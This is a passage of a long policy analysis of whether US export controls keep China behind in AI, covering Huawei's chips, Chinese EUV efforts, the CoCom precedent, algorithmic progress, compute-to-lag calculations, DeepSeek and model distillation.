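In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next chips. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Ascend 970 and 980 should follow in 2028 and 2029.

Huawei's new release dates may matter less than they seem to. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* gives the 960DT's speed as 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, almost exactly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's VR200, due at the end of 2026, is about nine times faster than the 960DT. The 960DT does twice as much calculation as the 950DT but has at least twice as much memory (288 gigabytes), so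 a company short of memory gains little by switching to it. Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand in China.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks weak chips are a smaller handicap than this suggests. On a podcast in 2026, he asked why China couldn't use four or ten times as many of them, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China doesn't have that many. Huang had claimed that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, but most of those go into products like cars and washing machines, and only about a million a year are useful for AI.

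Huawei follows Huang's advice as far as it can. Nvidia links 72 chips so closely that they work almost like one machine. Huawei says its newest system can link up to 8,192, though the version it showed in July 2026 had 1,024. At the full size, data going from one end of the system to the other has to pass through several shared connections, where congestion can delay it.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and will have 141,000 by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, then estimated how much power the site could use and how many chips that would run. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese site would do only 40% as much work as an Nvidia site with the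 same power supply.

Yet 81,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. If Huawei's engineers can link the buildings and keep the chips busy, a site with 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 could train a model with as much compute as Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

Keeping the chips busy is mainly a software problem. Nearly all AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, and Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives in general as bug-prone and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. They could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

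Software may be the easiest of Huawei's problems to solve, because fixing it takes no forbidden equipment. Developers who have to use Ascend chips find bugs that Huawei can then fix. Huawei has also changed the 950's design so that programming it is much like programming Nvidia's chips. Huawei expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027. Alibaba says it will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head.

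### China's EUV machines

China's biggest obstacle to making denser chips is its lack of domestic EUV machines. Reuters' sources said that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the team used parts from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at auction. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The official target for making one is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

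In October 2026, Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source and promised to sell it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that the light source's reported performance was far below what a factory needs. Experts told Jo they doubted China could build a viable machine within ten years.

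The light source is only one part of an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components. The mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, take months to make and align. Nikon and Canon once led the world in lithography but never managed to build an EUV machine. ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to produce EUV light, but the Shenzhen prototype was apparently already doing so. The sceptics may still be right about mass production, even though some of them were wrong about producing the light.

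China's progress with the older DUV technology suggests how long the remaining steps can take. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies had claimed working machines for years, but production of the first home-made immersion DUV machines began only in 2026. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

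Huawei also plans to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of the largest AI dies would. Huawei can still import most of the equipment for joining the layers, because the export controls hardly cover it. Huawei does not expect to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and Nvidia will probably be stacking denser circuits by 2028.

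### How China can supply itself and still fall behind

Some forecasts are much more optimistic about Chinese chipmakers. The bank UBS thinks they could supply nearly 90% of the AI processors sold in China in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's pessimistic figures because UBS is estimating their share of the Chinese market, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales.

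Chinese chipmakers can also gain market share because imports fall. In 2025 they delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI processors sold in China, or 41%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. If imports fell from 2.35 million to about 180,000 and Chinese deliveries stayed the same, the Chinese share would rise to 90%, but China would have less than half as many new chips as before.

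Chinese-made chips could make up 90% of supply and still meet less than 90% of demand, because Chinese companies can buy only the chips that exist. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage to get worse as its developers want more. Chip counts also ignore differences in quality, since a 950PR and a B300 each count as one. Chinese chipmakers could easily win nearly all of their home market by 2028 while the country's share of the world's computing power shrinks.

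### Do the controls help Huawei?

Huang and other critics say that the controls backfire. They argue that Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei instead, giving Huawei customers it could not have won in open competition. Huawei uses their money to develop its next chip and their complaints to improve its software. The Chinese government adds subsidies because it now regards foreign chips as unreliable. Nvidia, meanwhile, loses sales that would have paid for research, along with Chinese programmers who would have kept writing for CUDA.

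Chinese-made chips have already replaced many imported ones. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Nvidia says it had 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Its share was about 55% in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said it is zero.

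But the controls are only part of the reason. China published Made in China 2025, its plan to become a leader in industries such as semiconductors, in 2015, four years before Washington cut Huawei off from American technology and seven before the first AI chip controls. Beijing also created a good part of Huawei's guaranteed demand by turning away the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed their sale, and by telling data centres that receive state money to use only Chinese chips.

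Critics can fairly answer that nobody can infer from a 2015 plan how hard Beijing would have pushed it without the controls. Beijing might have let Alibaba keep buying from Nvidia if it had never feared losing the supply. Still, Beijing has reason to promote the idea that the controls don't work. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, makes that case by presenting a string of Chinese advances as progress made despite tightening US restrictions. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean expert on EUV, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington to lift the restrictions.

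The objection that export controls help Chinese chipmakers is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the machines that make them. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, but without EUV machines and good HBM, Huawei can't make enough chips for them. According to AI Frontiers, China would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. SMIC would probably then have bought many more and could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC.

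Any estimate of how many advanced chips China would make without export controls is speculative, but its record with older kinds of chips is a useful comparison. China could freely buy the equipment to make older chips, and it expanded production so fast that Western companies cut back their own investment. It could not buy the equipment for advanced chips, and it remained a marginal producer of them. So the controls have almost certainly reduced the number of advanced chips China makes today.

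Export controls may still hurt the United States later by helping China develop its own lithography machines. SMIC would have little reason to try a Chinese machine if it could buy all the ASML machines it wanted, and such machines rarely improve unless chipmakers use them. If the controls eventually leave China with its own EUV industry, the United States will have given up its best means of pressure in exchange for some years of Chinese chip shortages. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends largely on what happens in AI during those years.

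### What CoCom did to the Soviet Union

The United States and its allies have run a technology embargo before, through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Members agreed not to sell listed goods to communist countries, and the lists came to include computers and chipmaking equipment. China was also a target, and for a time it faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union.

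Studies of CoCom disagree about how much it delayed the Soviet Union. In *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson made an early version of the argument that controls backfire. He concluded that the early embargo had done little to hold back Soviet economic or military power and had tied Eastern Europe more closely to Moscow. In 1985 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from about ten years to about five, largely because of Western equipment the Soviets had bought or stolen. A panel of the US National Academies, in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), also found that Soviet efforts to get Western technology were massive and often successful, and estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9 billion a year.

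Those findings suggest that a lot of restricted technology got past the embargo, but that the embargo still mattered, since Soviet industry caught up fastest when it got Western machines. It is hard to tell how much the embargo delayed Soviet industry, because the Soviet Union had plenty of other problems. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller blames much of the Soviet lag on the policy of copying American chips. By the time Soviet engineers could reproduce a chip, American companies had moved on to newer ones.

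The CoCom embargo did not prevent the Soviet Union from building hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles or integrated circuits. Soviet factories made each generation of chip some years after American ones did, and they never caught up. That lag would be a great success for the embargo if the aim were to stay ahead in a race with no end. It is less encouraging if the aim is to keep a country from ever reaching a particular level, because a country that stays five years behind will still reach it.

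China is also much harder to hold back than the Soviet Union was. It has competing private companies, customers worldwide and far more money, and it can still buy many of ASML's DUV machines. A lag as long as the Soviet one would be surprising, although Soviet engineers tried for more than forty years and never closed theirs.

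## Whether better algorithms can make up for fewer chips

Given enough time, better algorithms would probably let China reach any fixed level of AI with the chips it already has. Developers have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability by roughly sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes a million chips to train in 2026 would take fewer than 5,000 in 2029. But better algorithms do much less to help China catch up with the United States, because American laboratories can use the same improvements and have many more chips.

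The fourth premise, that better algorithms cannot make up for fewer chips, is therefore weak support for the prevention claim. It still holds if algorithmic progress stalls, or if the United States reaches AGI first and uses it to stop China from doing the same. The lead claim requires only that American algorithms be about as good as Chinese ones, and they seem to be.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute. Researchers combine it with the supply of chips in one quantity, effective compute:

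E = A × C

C is physical compute, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, measured against a starting point such as the methods of 2020. A laboratory with 25,000 chips and methods four times as efficient has the same effective compute as one with 100,000 chips and ordinary methods. "Algorithms" is used loosely here to cover the model's design, the training procedure, and usually the choice of training data.

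Because the effects of chips and algorithmic efficiency multiply, a country with a sixteenth of its rivals' chips needs algorithms 16 times as efficient to match them. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, its researchers would have to be about a year and a half ahead of everyone else and keep rivals from learning their methods.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms when no developer can keep them secret. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability as it gets cheaper. The performance effect is that every developer gets more from the compute it already has, so those with the most compute tend to reach new capabilities first. Suppose the United States has 16 units of effective compute and China has one. If everyone's methods improve sixfold over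 a year, they will have 96 and six. China will be able to build models it couldn't have built a year earlier, but the United States will still have 16 times as much effective compute.

The access effect undermines the claim that export controls can keep China from reaching AGI. Suppose AGI took a training run of 10^30 operations with the methods of 2026, about a hundred times what all the chips inside China could do in 100 days. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the requirement would fall to China's level in about two and a half years, even if China never got another chip. At threefold a year, it would take a little over four years. The improvement may not continue for that long, and some of it depends on compute, but the controls would prevent China from reaching AGI only if the improvement stopped before then.

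### How fast algorithms improve

AI algorithms have improved unusually quickly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey of older fields, including chess programs and physics simulations, where better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. In many areas of computing, better algorithms double effective compute every one to two years, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). For language models, the usual estimate from that work is about threefold a year, or a doubling every seven or eight months. The computing power that a dollar buys grows only about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

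The figure of sixfold comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had to solve an awkward problem first. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, go out of date quickly, because models soon score close to 100% on them, so no single test can compare a model from 2020 with one from 2025. The researchers took 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and placed all the models and tests on one scale:

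score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

The next step was to separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. Meta trained its Llama models in families, using the same method at several sizes, so differences in capability within a family come almost entirely from compute. On average across three families, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 points. After allowing for growth in compute, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models still rose by about 0.30 points a year. To match one year of that gain with the old methods,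 a laboratory would have needed about six times the compute.

That estimate is very uncertain. The measured effect of compute differs across the three families, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply twentyfold, which made the researchers suspicious, but they had no strong reason to leave those models out. When they looked at the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of two to sixfold, and Amodei guessed fourfold in early 2025.

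The method also counts some gains as algorithmic even though they depend on chips. It compares models by their training compute, but many recent models do better because they do more computation before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to inference. A country short of chips can learn this technique and still struggle to offer it to millions of users.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known training method and public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of a run of 10^26, and they left out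 everything that laboratories keep secret or do after the first stage of training.

thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* attributes OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to those later stages and the shift to reasoning models. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's score on Anthropic's index rose from 127 to 149 with almost no change in how well the models predicted text, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

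All this fits Kaplan's view that algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains. Kaplan can see Anthropic's training records, so this is better evidence than an outsider's estimate, but it covers only one company in detail. Readers could also easily credit algorithms with progress that chips made possible if a laboratory uses most of its chips to find better algorithms and few to train the final model.

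### From a compute ratio to a lag

With a few assumptions, a difference in compute can be turned into a difference in time. Suppose American laboratories have *k* times the compute of Chinese ones, both sides have equally good algorithms, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year on both sides. After *t* years, China has g^t times what it has now. It reaches America's present level when g^t = k, so:

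lag in years = ln k / ln g

(The "ln" stands for the natural logarithm.)

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. This ratio compares groups of laboratories, which may partly explain why it is higher than the ratios between the two countries. The institute concluded that the compute advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Together, the ratio and the lead imply a *g* of about 13.

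Other evidence gives a similar *g*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying that by the report's range for algorithms gives a *g* between 10 and 30, and a lag between 10 and 14 months. The numbers from Ho and colleagues allow a more direct check. Sixteen times the compute adds about 0.47 points on their scale, and the best models gain 0.55 points a year, so the lag should be about ten months. This check is less independent than it looks, because the Institute for Progress worked from the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*, and that index uses the same method as Ho and colleagues.

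If progress is slower, the same shortage of chips causes a much longer lag. If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved threefold a year, *g* would be 3, and a 16-fold ratio would mean a lag of two and a half years. The table gives the lag in months for several ratios.

| US compute as a multiple of China's | g = 3 | g = 13 | g = 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
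| 16 | 30 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 37 | 16 | 8 |

The last column shows the lags if progress becomes twice as fast as at *g* = 13, which squares *g* and halves every lag. Such a speedup may be starting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the evaluator METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the change.

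The bottom row approximates what would happen if the United States closed every loophole. China gets an estimated 46% of its compute from smuggled and rented chips. If its laboratories lost that share and nothing replaced it, the ratio would rise from 16 to about 30, and the lag would grow by about three months at *g* = 13. Losing only the rented chips, 24% of the total, would add less than six weeks. These effects are small relative to the losses because, at *g* = 13, each doubling of America's advantage adds only a little over three months.

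The lag Anthropic hopes for is harder to achieve through chips alone than its policy paper might suggest. For a 12-month lead, American laboratories need 13 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which they apparently already have, but for a 24-month lead they need 169 times as much. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028. If the compute held by the two countries' laboratories reached that ratio, the lag would be about 21 months. But stocks of compute change more slowly than production, and not all of Nvidia's chips go to Americans.

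The loss of rented chips is already affecting some Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The effect on individual companies could differ widely from the average. At *g* = 13, a company that rented three-quarters of its compute and lost all of that share would fall back by about six and a half months, while one that owned its chips would lose little time. The article says that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, instead of three to six, but it attributes part of this to American laboratories making their models harder to copy.

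### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same growth rate for both countries, but export controls are meant to make China's compute grow more slowly. If China got no more chips and only its algorithms improved, at sixfold a year, it would take about 19 months instead of 13 to reach America's current level. America's lead would have grown by then, and China would take even longer to match each later level. The lead would also grow if AI sped up research in American laboratories but not in Chinese ones.

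The formula also leaves out how each country divides up its chips. If China pooled its chips, as in AI Futures Project's scenario, and the leading American project had only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, the lag would be two or three months at *g* = 13. The group expected three to six months, so it seems to have thought that the Americans would have other advantages or that progress would be slower.

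Effective compute also does not distinguish between training and inference. A country can match a model's ability 13 months later and still run only a sixteenth as many copies of it, because algorithms that reduce the compute needed to run a model do so for everyone.

Most of all, the formula treats the two sides' algorithms as equal. Suppose Chinese laboratories learn each new method *d* years after American ones, and algorithms improve *a*-fold a year:

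lag in years = (ln k + d × ln a) / ln g

If *a* is 6 and the other figures stay the same, a six-month delay lengthens the lag from 13 months to about 17. Keeping methods secret for half a year would therefore give the Americans more time than removing every smuggled and rented chip from China.

### Can Chinese algorithms be as good?

Chinese laboratories get a great deal of American research for free. For years, AI researchers everywhere published their methods for anyone to use. Of the 17 innovations that one study traced in DeepSeek's V3 model, 12 came from other groups. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese engineers can also read American blog posts about promising techniques, and some ideas get out at San Francisco parties. China also has talented researchers who can use this work. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China,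 and a growing number are staying there to work.

Barnett (2025) traced DeepSeek's innovations as part of a broader attempt to find out how much compute it takes to invent a new algorithm. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations behind DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading models whose makers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and, where possible, recorded how fast the hardware was.

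Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could do the same work in just over a day. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do exactly the same arithmetic, so they could be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time, since a method for spreading work over hundreds of chips has to be tested on that many.

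Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have discovered with strictly limited computing power. They could have discovered about half using no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The share was also about half when the limit was eight H100s. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in countries such as China, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work.

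The study supports that conclusion only partly. Barnett counted the experiments that appeared in published papers, not the ones that failed. A researcher who already knows which idea will work needs very little compute, but laboratories don't know, so they need a lot. Barnett also counted the first demonstration of an idea but sometimes left out the later, larger tests that showed it was worth using. The study leaves out the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as methods for the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

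The number of operations used to develop each innovation has also risen, by about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the increase. If this continues, by 2028 a typical innovation will need about 10^24 operations, or roughly a month's work for 1,000 H100s. That would be a serious obstacle for a university, but 1,000 H100s is less than a thousandth of China's compute, so a large Chinese company could still run many such experiments, though fewer than its American rivals.

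American companies can afford far more compute than Chinese ones. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic cannot see their records, so it may be wrong, but its belief fits the idea that laboratories with more compute also tend to find better algorithms.

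Some people argue instead that scarcity makes Chinese researchers more inventive. Brookings notes that Chinese policymakers and companies emphasize efficient models more than a race to AGI, and Barnett thinks strict limits could plausibly push researchers towards methods that need less compute. The gap between Chinese and American models is about half as large as would be expected from the compute ratio. If algorithms alone explained the smaller gap, Chinese methods would have to be about four times as efficient as American ones, a lead of about nine months at the usual pace of algorithmic progress.

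A lead that large is hard to believe, mainly because Chinese laboratories publish so many of their methods that American engineers could adopt a fourfold saving themselves. ChinaTalk gives the same reason for doubt, and adds that American innovations greatly outnumber Chinese ones. ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress both attribute much of the difference to distillation, which means training models on the outputs of stronger ones.

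### Gains that appear only in large runs

Small experiments are also limited because some algorithms work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) when they tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small modern models and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Other known innovations might add up to another factor of ten, which still left most of the improvement unexplained.

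The missing part depended mostly on the size of the training run. Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage over them grows with the size of the training run. By extending that trend to the largest runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold. Much of what researchers had measured as steady algorithmic progress therefore came from using one invention with ever more compute, and small models had improved much more slowly. This may partly explain why Patel and Han found such slow progress in their tiny models.

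If algorithms help most in the biggest runs, then *A* in the formula is larger for the country with more compute, by an amount that depends on how much the two countries' runs differ in size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If the benefit rose smoothly between those sizes, a run 16 times larger would get about 1.4 times as much from the technique. At *g* = 13, that equals about six weeks of algorithmic progress. The disadvantage would be modest for Alibaba or DeepSeek, but much larger for a researcher with only a few university machines.

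Discovering better algorithms is the bigger problem for a laboratory with few chips. A technique that looks useless in a small test might work very well in a large one, and only a laboratory with enough chips to run the large test will find out. Chinese laboratories can skip these tests when an American company reveals that a technique works, but they would have to run their own to get ahead.

### Researchers in place of chips

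Whether a laboratory can make up for missing compute with more or better researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which economists usually estimate from how employers respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity well above 1 means one input easily replaces the other. At zero, a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, as a haulage company needs one driver for each lorry.

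Suppose, purely for illustration, that Chinese laboratories have as many researchers as American ones but a sixteenth of the compute, and that both inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity | Chinese research output, as a share of American | Researchers needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | No number is enough |
| 1 | 25% | 16 times as many |
| 2.6 | 43% | 2.6 times as many |

If the elasticity is 2.6, China could plausibly make up for most of the chip shortage by hiring more engineers, but if it is zero, its large supply of engineers would not help at all.

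The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), produced two conflicting estimates from about ten years of data on spending, staff and compute at four AI laboratories. The elasticity was about 2.6 when Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute equally, but about zero when they assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the current best models.

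The results conflict because the two calculations count experiments differently. In one, compute seems to substitute easily for labour, because laboratories bought far more of it per researcher as it became much cheaper over those years. The other counts only nearly full-sized experiments. The leading models grew so quickly that the number of these a laboratory could afford hardly increased, so researchers never had the chance to swap labour for compute. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since some ideas work in small tests and others don't, but data from four companies can't settle the question.

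In a survey reported in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 40% of the team's staff. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, and compute was the scarce one, nobody would trade compute for the extra labour that agents provide. So the elasticity of substitution between them is probably above zero, at least for small changes over a few months. But a 30% cut in compute is much smaller than the gap facing a lab with a sixteenth of its rival's compute.

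The same report shows why an advantage in people may not last. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. AI agents run on chips, so if laboratories use them for a growing share of research, the country with more compute will also have more labour, and China's engineers will give it less of an advantage.

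### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and both sides of the argument have cited them since. V3 was a general language model, and R1 was the same model with additional reinforcement learning that taught it to reason at length before replying. R1's results were close to those of OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model of this kind. Investors seemed to conclude that good AI no longer needed so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

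The well-known figure of about $6 million is the cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek's technical report bases it on 2.8 million hours of H800 chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and excludes earlier research and experiments. The training run used 2,048 chips for about two months and took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth as many as a run of 10^26 operations.

DeepSeek saved compute in several ways. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a few of its many parts for any given word, so it used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than longer ones. It also set aside part of each processor to manage communication between chips, because Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with the first American rules. Without that restriction, DeepSeek would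 have had less reason to do this work, which supports the idea that scarcity encourages invention.

The size of the saving depends on which model V3 is compared with. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, more than 11 times as many as V3, yet V3 beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. At sixfold a year, ordinary progress over five months explains only a factor of two. But Meta had chosen a simpler design because it was more stable to train, so its model was a poor measure of what American laboratories could do. Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's models and found V3's cost roughly in line with the usual trend.

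DeepSeek showed that a laboratory with few chips and good ideas could build a model close to the best. That undercuts the hope that export controls would keep Chinese laboratories far from the frontier. But V3 is a weak test of the controls, because until October 2023 Washington allowed China to buy the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100.

The other reading emphasizes the chips that V3's final training run did not use. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation, so the run used around 4% of them for two months. The rest were available for experiments, R1's practice and serving users. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls have trouble stopping any single training run but do more damage to a whole industry. Some months before V3 appeared, Liang complained that the chip bans were the problem, which also fits this view.

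The second reading better explains what happened over the next two years. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six months behind American ones in late 2026, whereas Chinese laboratories should have caught up or pulled ahead by then if DeepSeek's methods had made chips unimportant. DeepSeek had published V3's methods and released the model for anyone to download, so American laboratories could adopt whatever they found useful and apply it to more chips. At *g* = 13, a secret fourfold gain would have moved DeepSeek forward about six months relative to them, but only until they discovered it themselves.

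## Whether China can copy what it cannot afford to discover

Chinese laboratories have probably made up several months of their lag by copying American models. The Institute for Progress estimates the gain at six and a half months, about half of the lag that China's shortage of compute would cause alone. The estimate is rough, and several researchers think copying gets too much credit for Chinese progress. But the fifth premise, that China cannot cheaply copy what American laboratories have paid to develop, did not hold for most of 2026. It may hold better in 2027, because American companies have begun to guard their models more closely.

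### Why following is cheaper

A laboratory that follows a leader spends money on far fewer failed ideas than the leader did, because it can see which ideas worked and often read how. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that the same thing is possible and worth serious effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several laboratories also built reasoning models after OpenAI released o1.

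ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to escape the wind. Copying a model's outputs is only one form. American laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, and months later the sellers often offer them to more buyers for far less.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the compute needed to train a model falls once another model has reached the same level of ability. The median is 16-fold a year and a weighted average is 60-fold, both much faster than the usual sixfold estimate for progress at the frontier. A country that got no new chips would need a year at the 16-fold rate, or about eight months at the 60-fold rate, to match a model trained with 16 times its compute. At the sixfold rate it would need 19 months.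 The faster rates probably include some copying, because a model trained with little compute looks very efficient if it learned from one trained with much more.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller, and American companies still use it to make cheap versions of their own large models. To copy a rival by distillation, a laboratory sends the rival's model many questions and tasks, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to produce the good ones.

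Distillation saves the most computing power on reinforcement learning, because a worked solution gives a model something to imitate at every step, while reinforcement learning may tell it only whether it succeeded. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. It also reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

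Skills transfer well from a stronger model to a weaker one if they are visible in the output and a computer can check them. Coding is the best example, and in ChinaTalk's view it is where Chinese laboratories have copied most and come closest to American ones. The stronger model can also grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme and so obtained a training signal for its own reinforcement learning.

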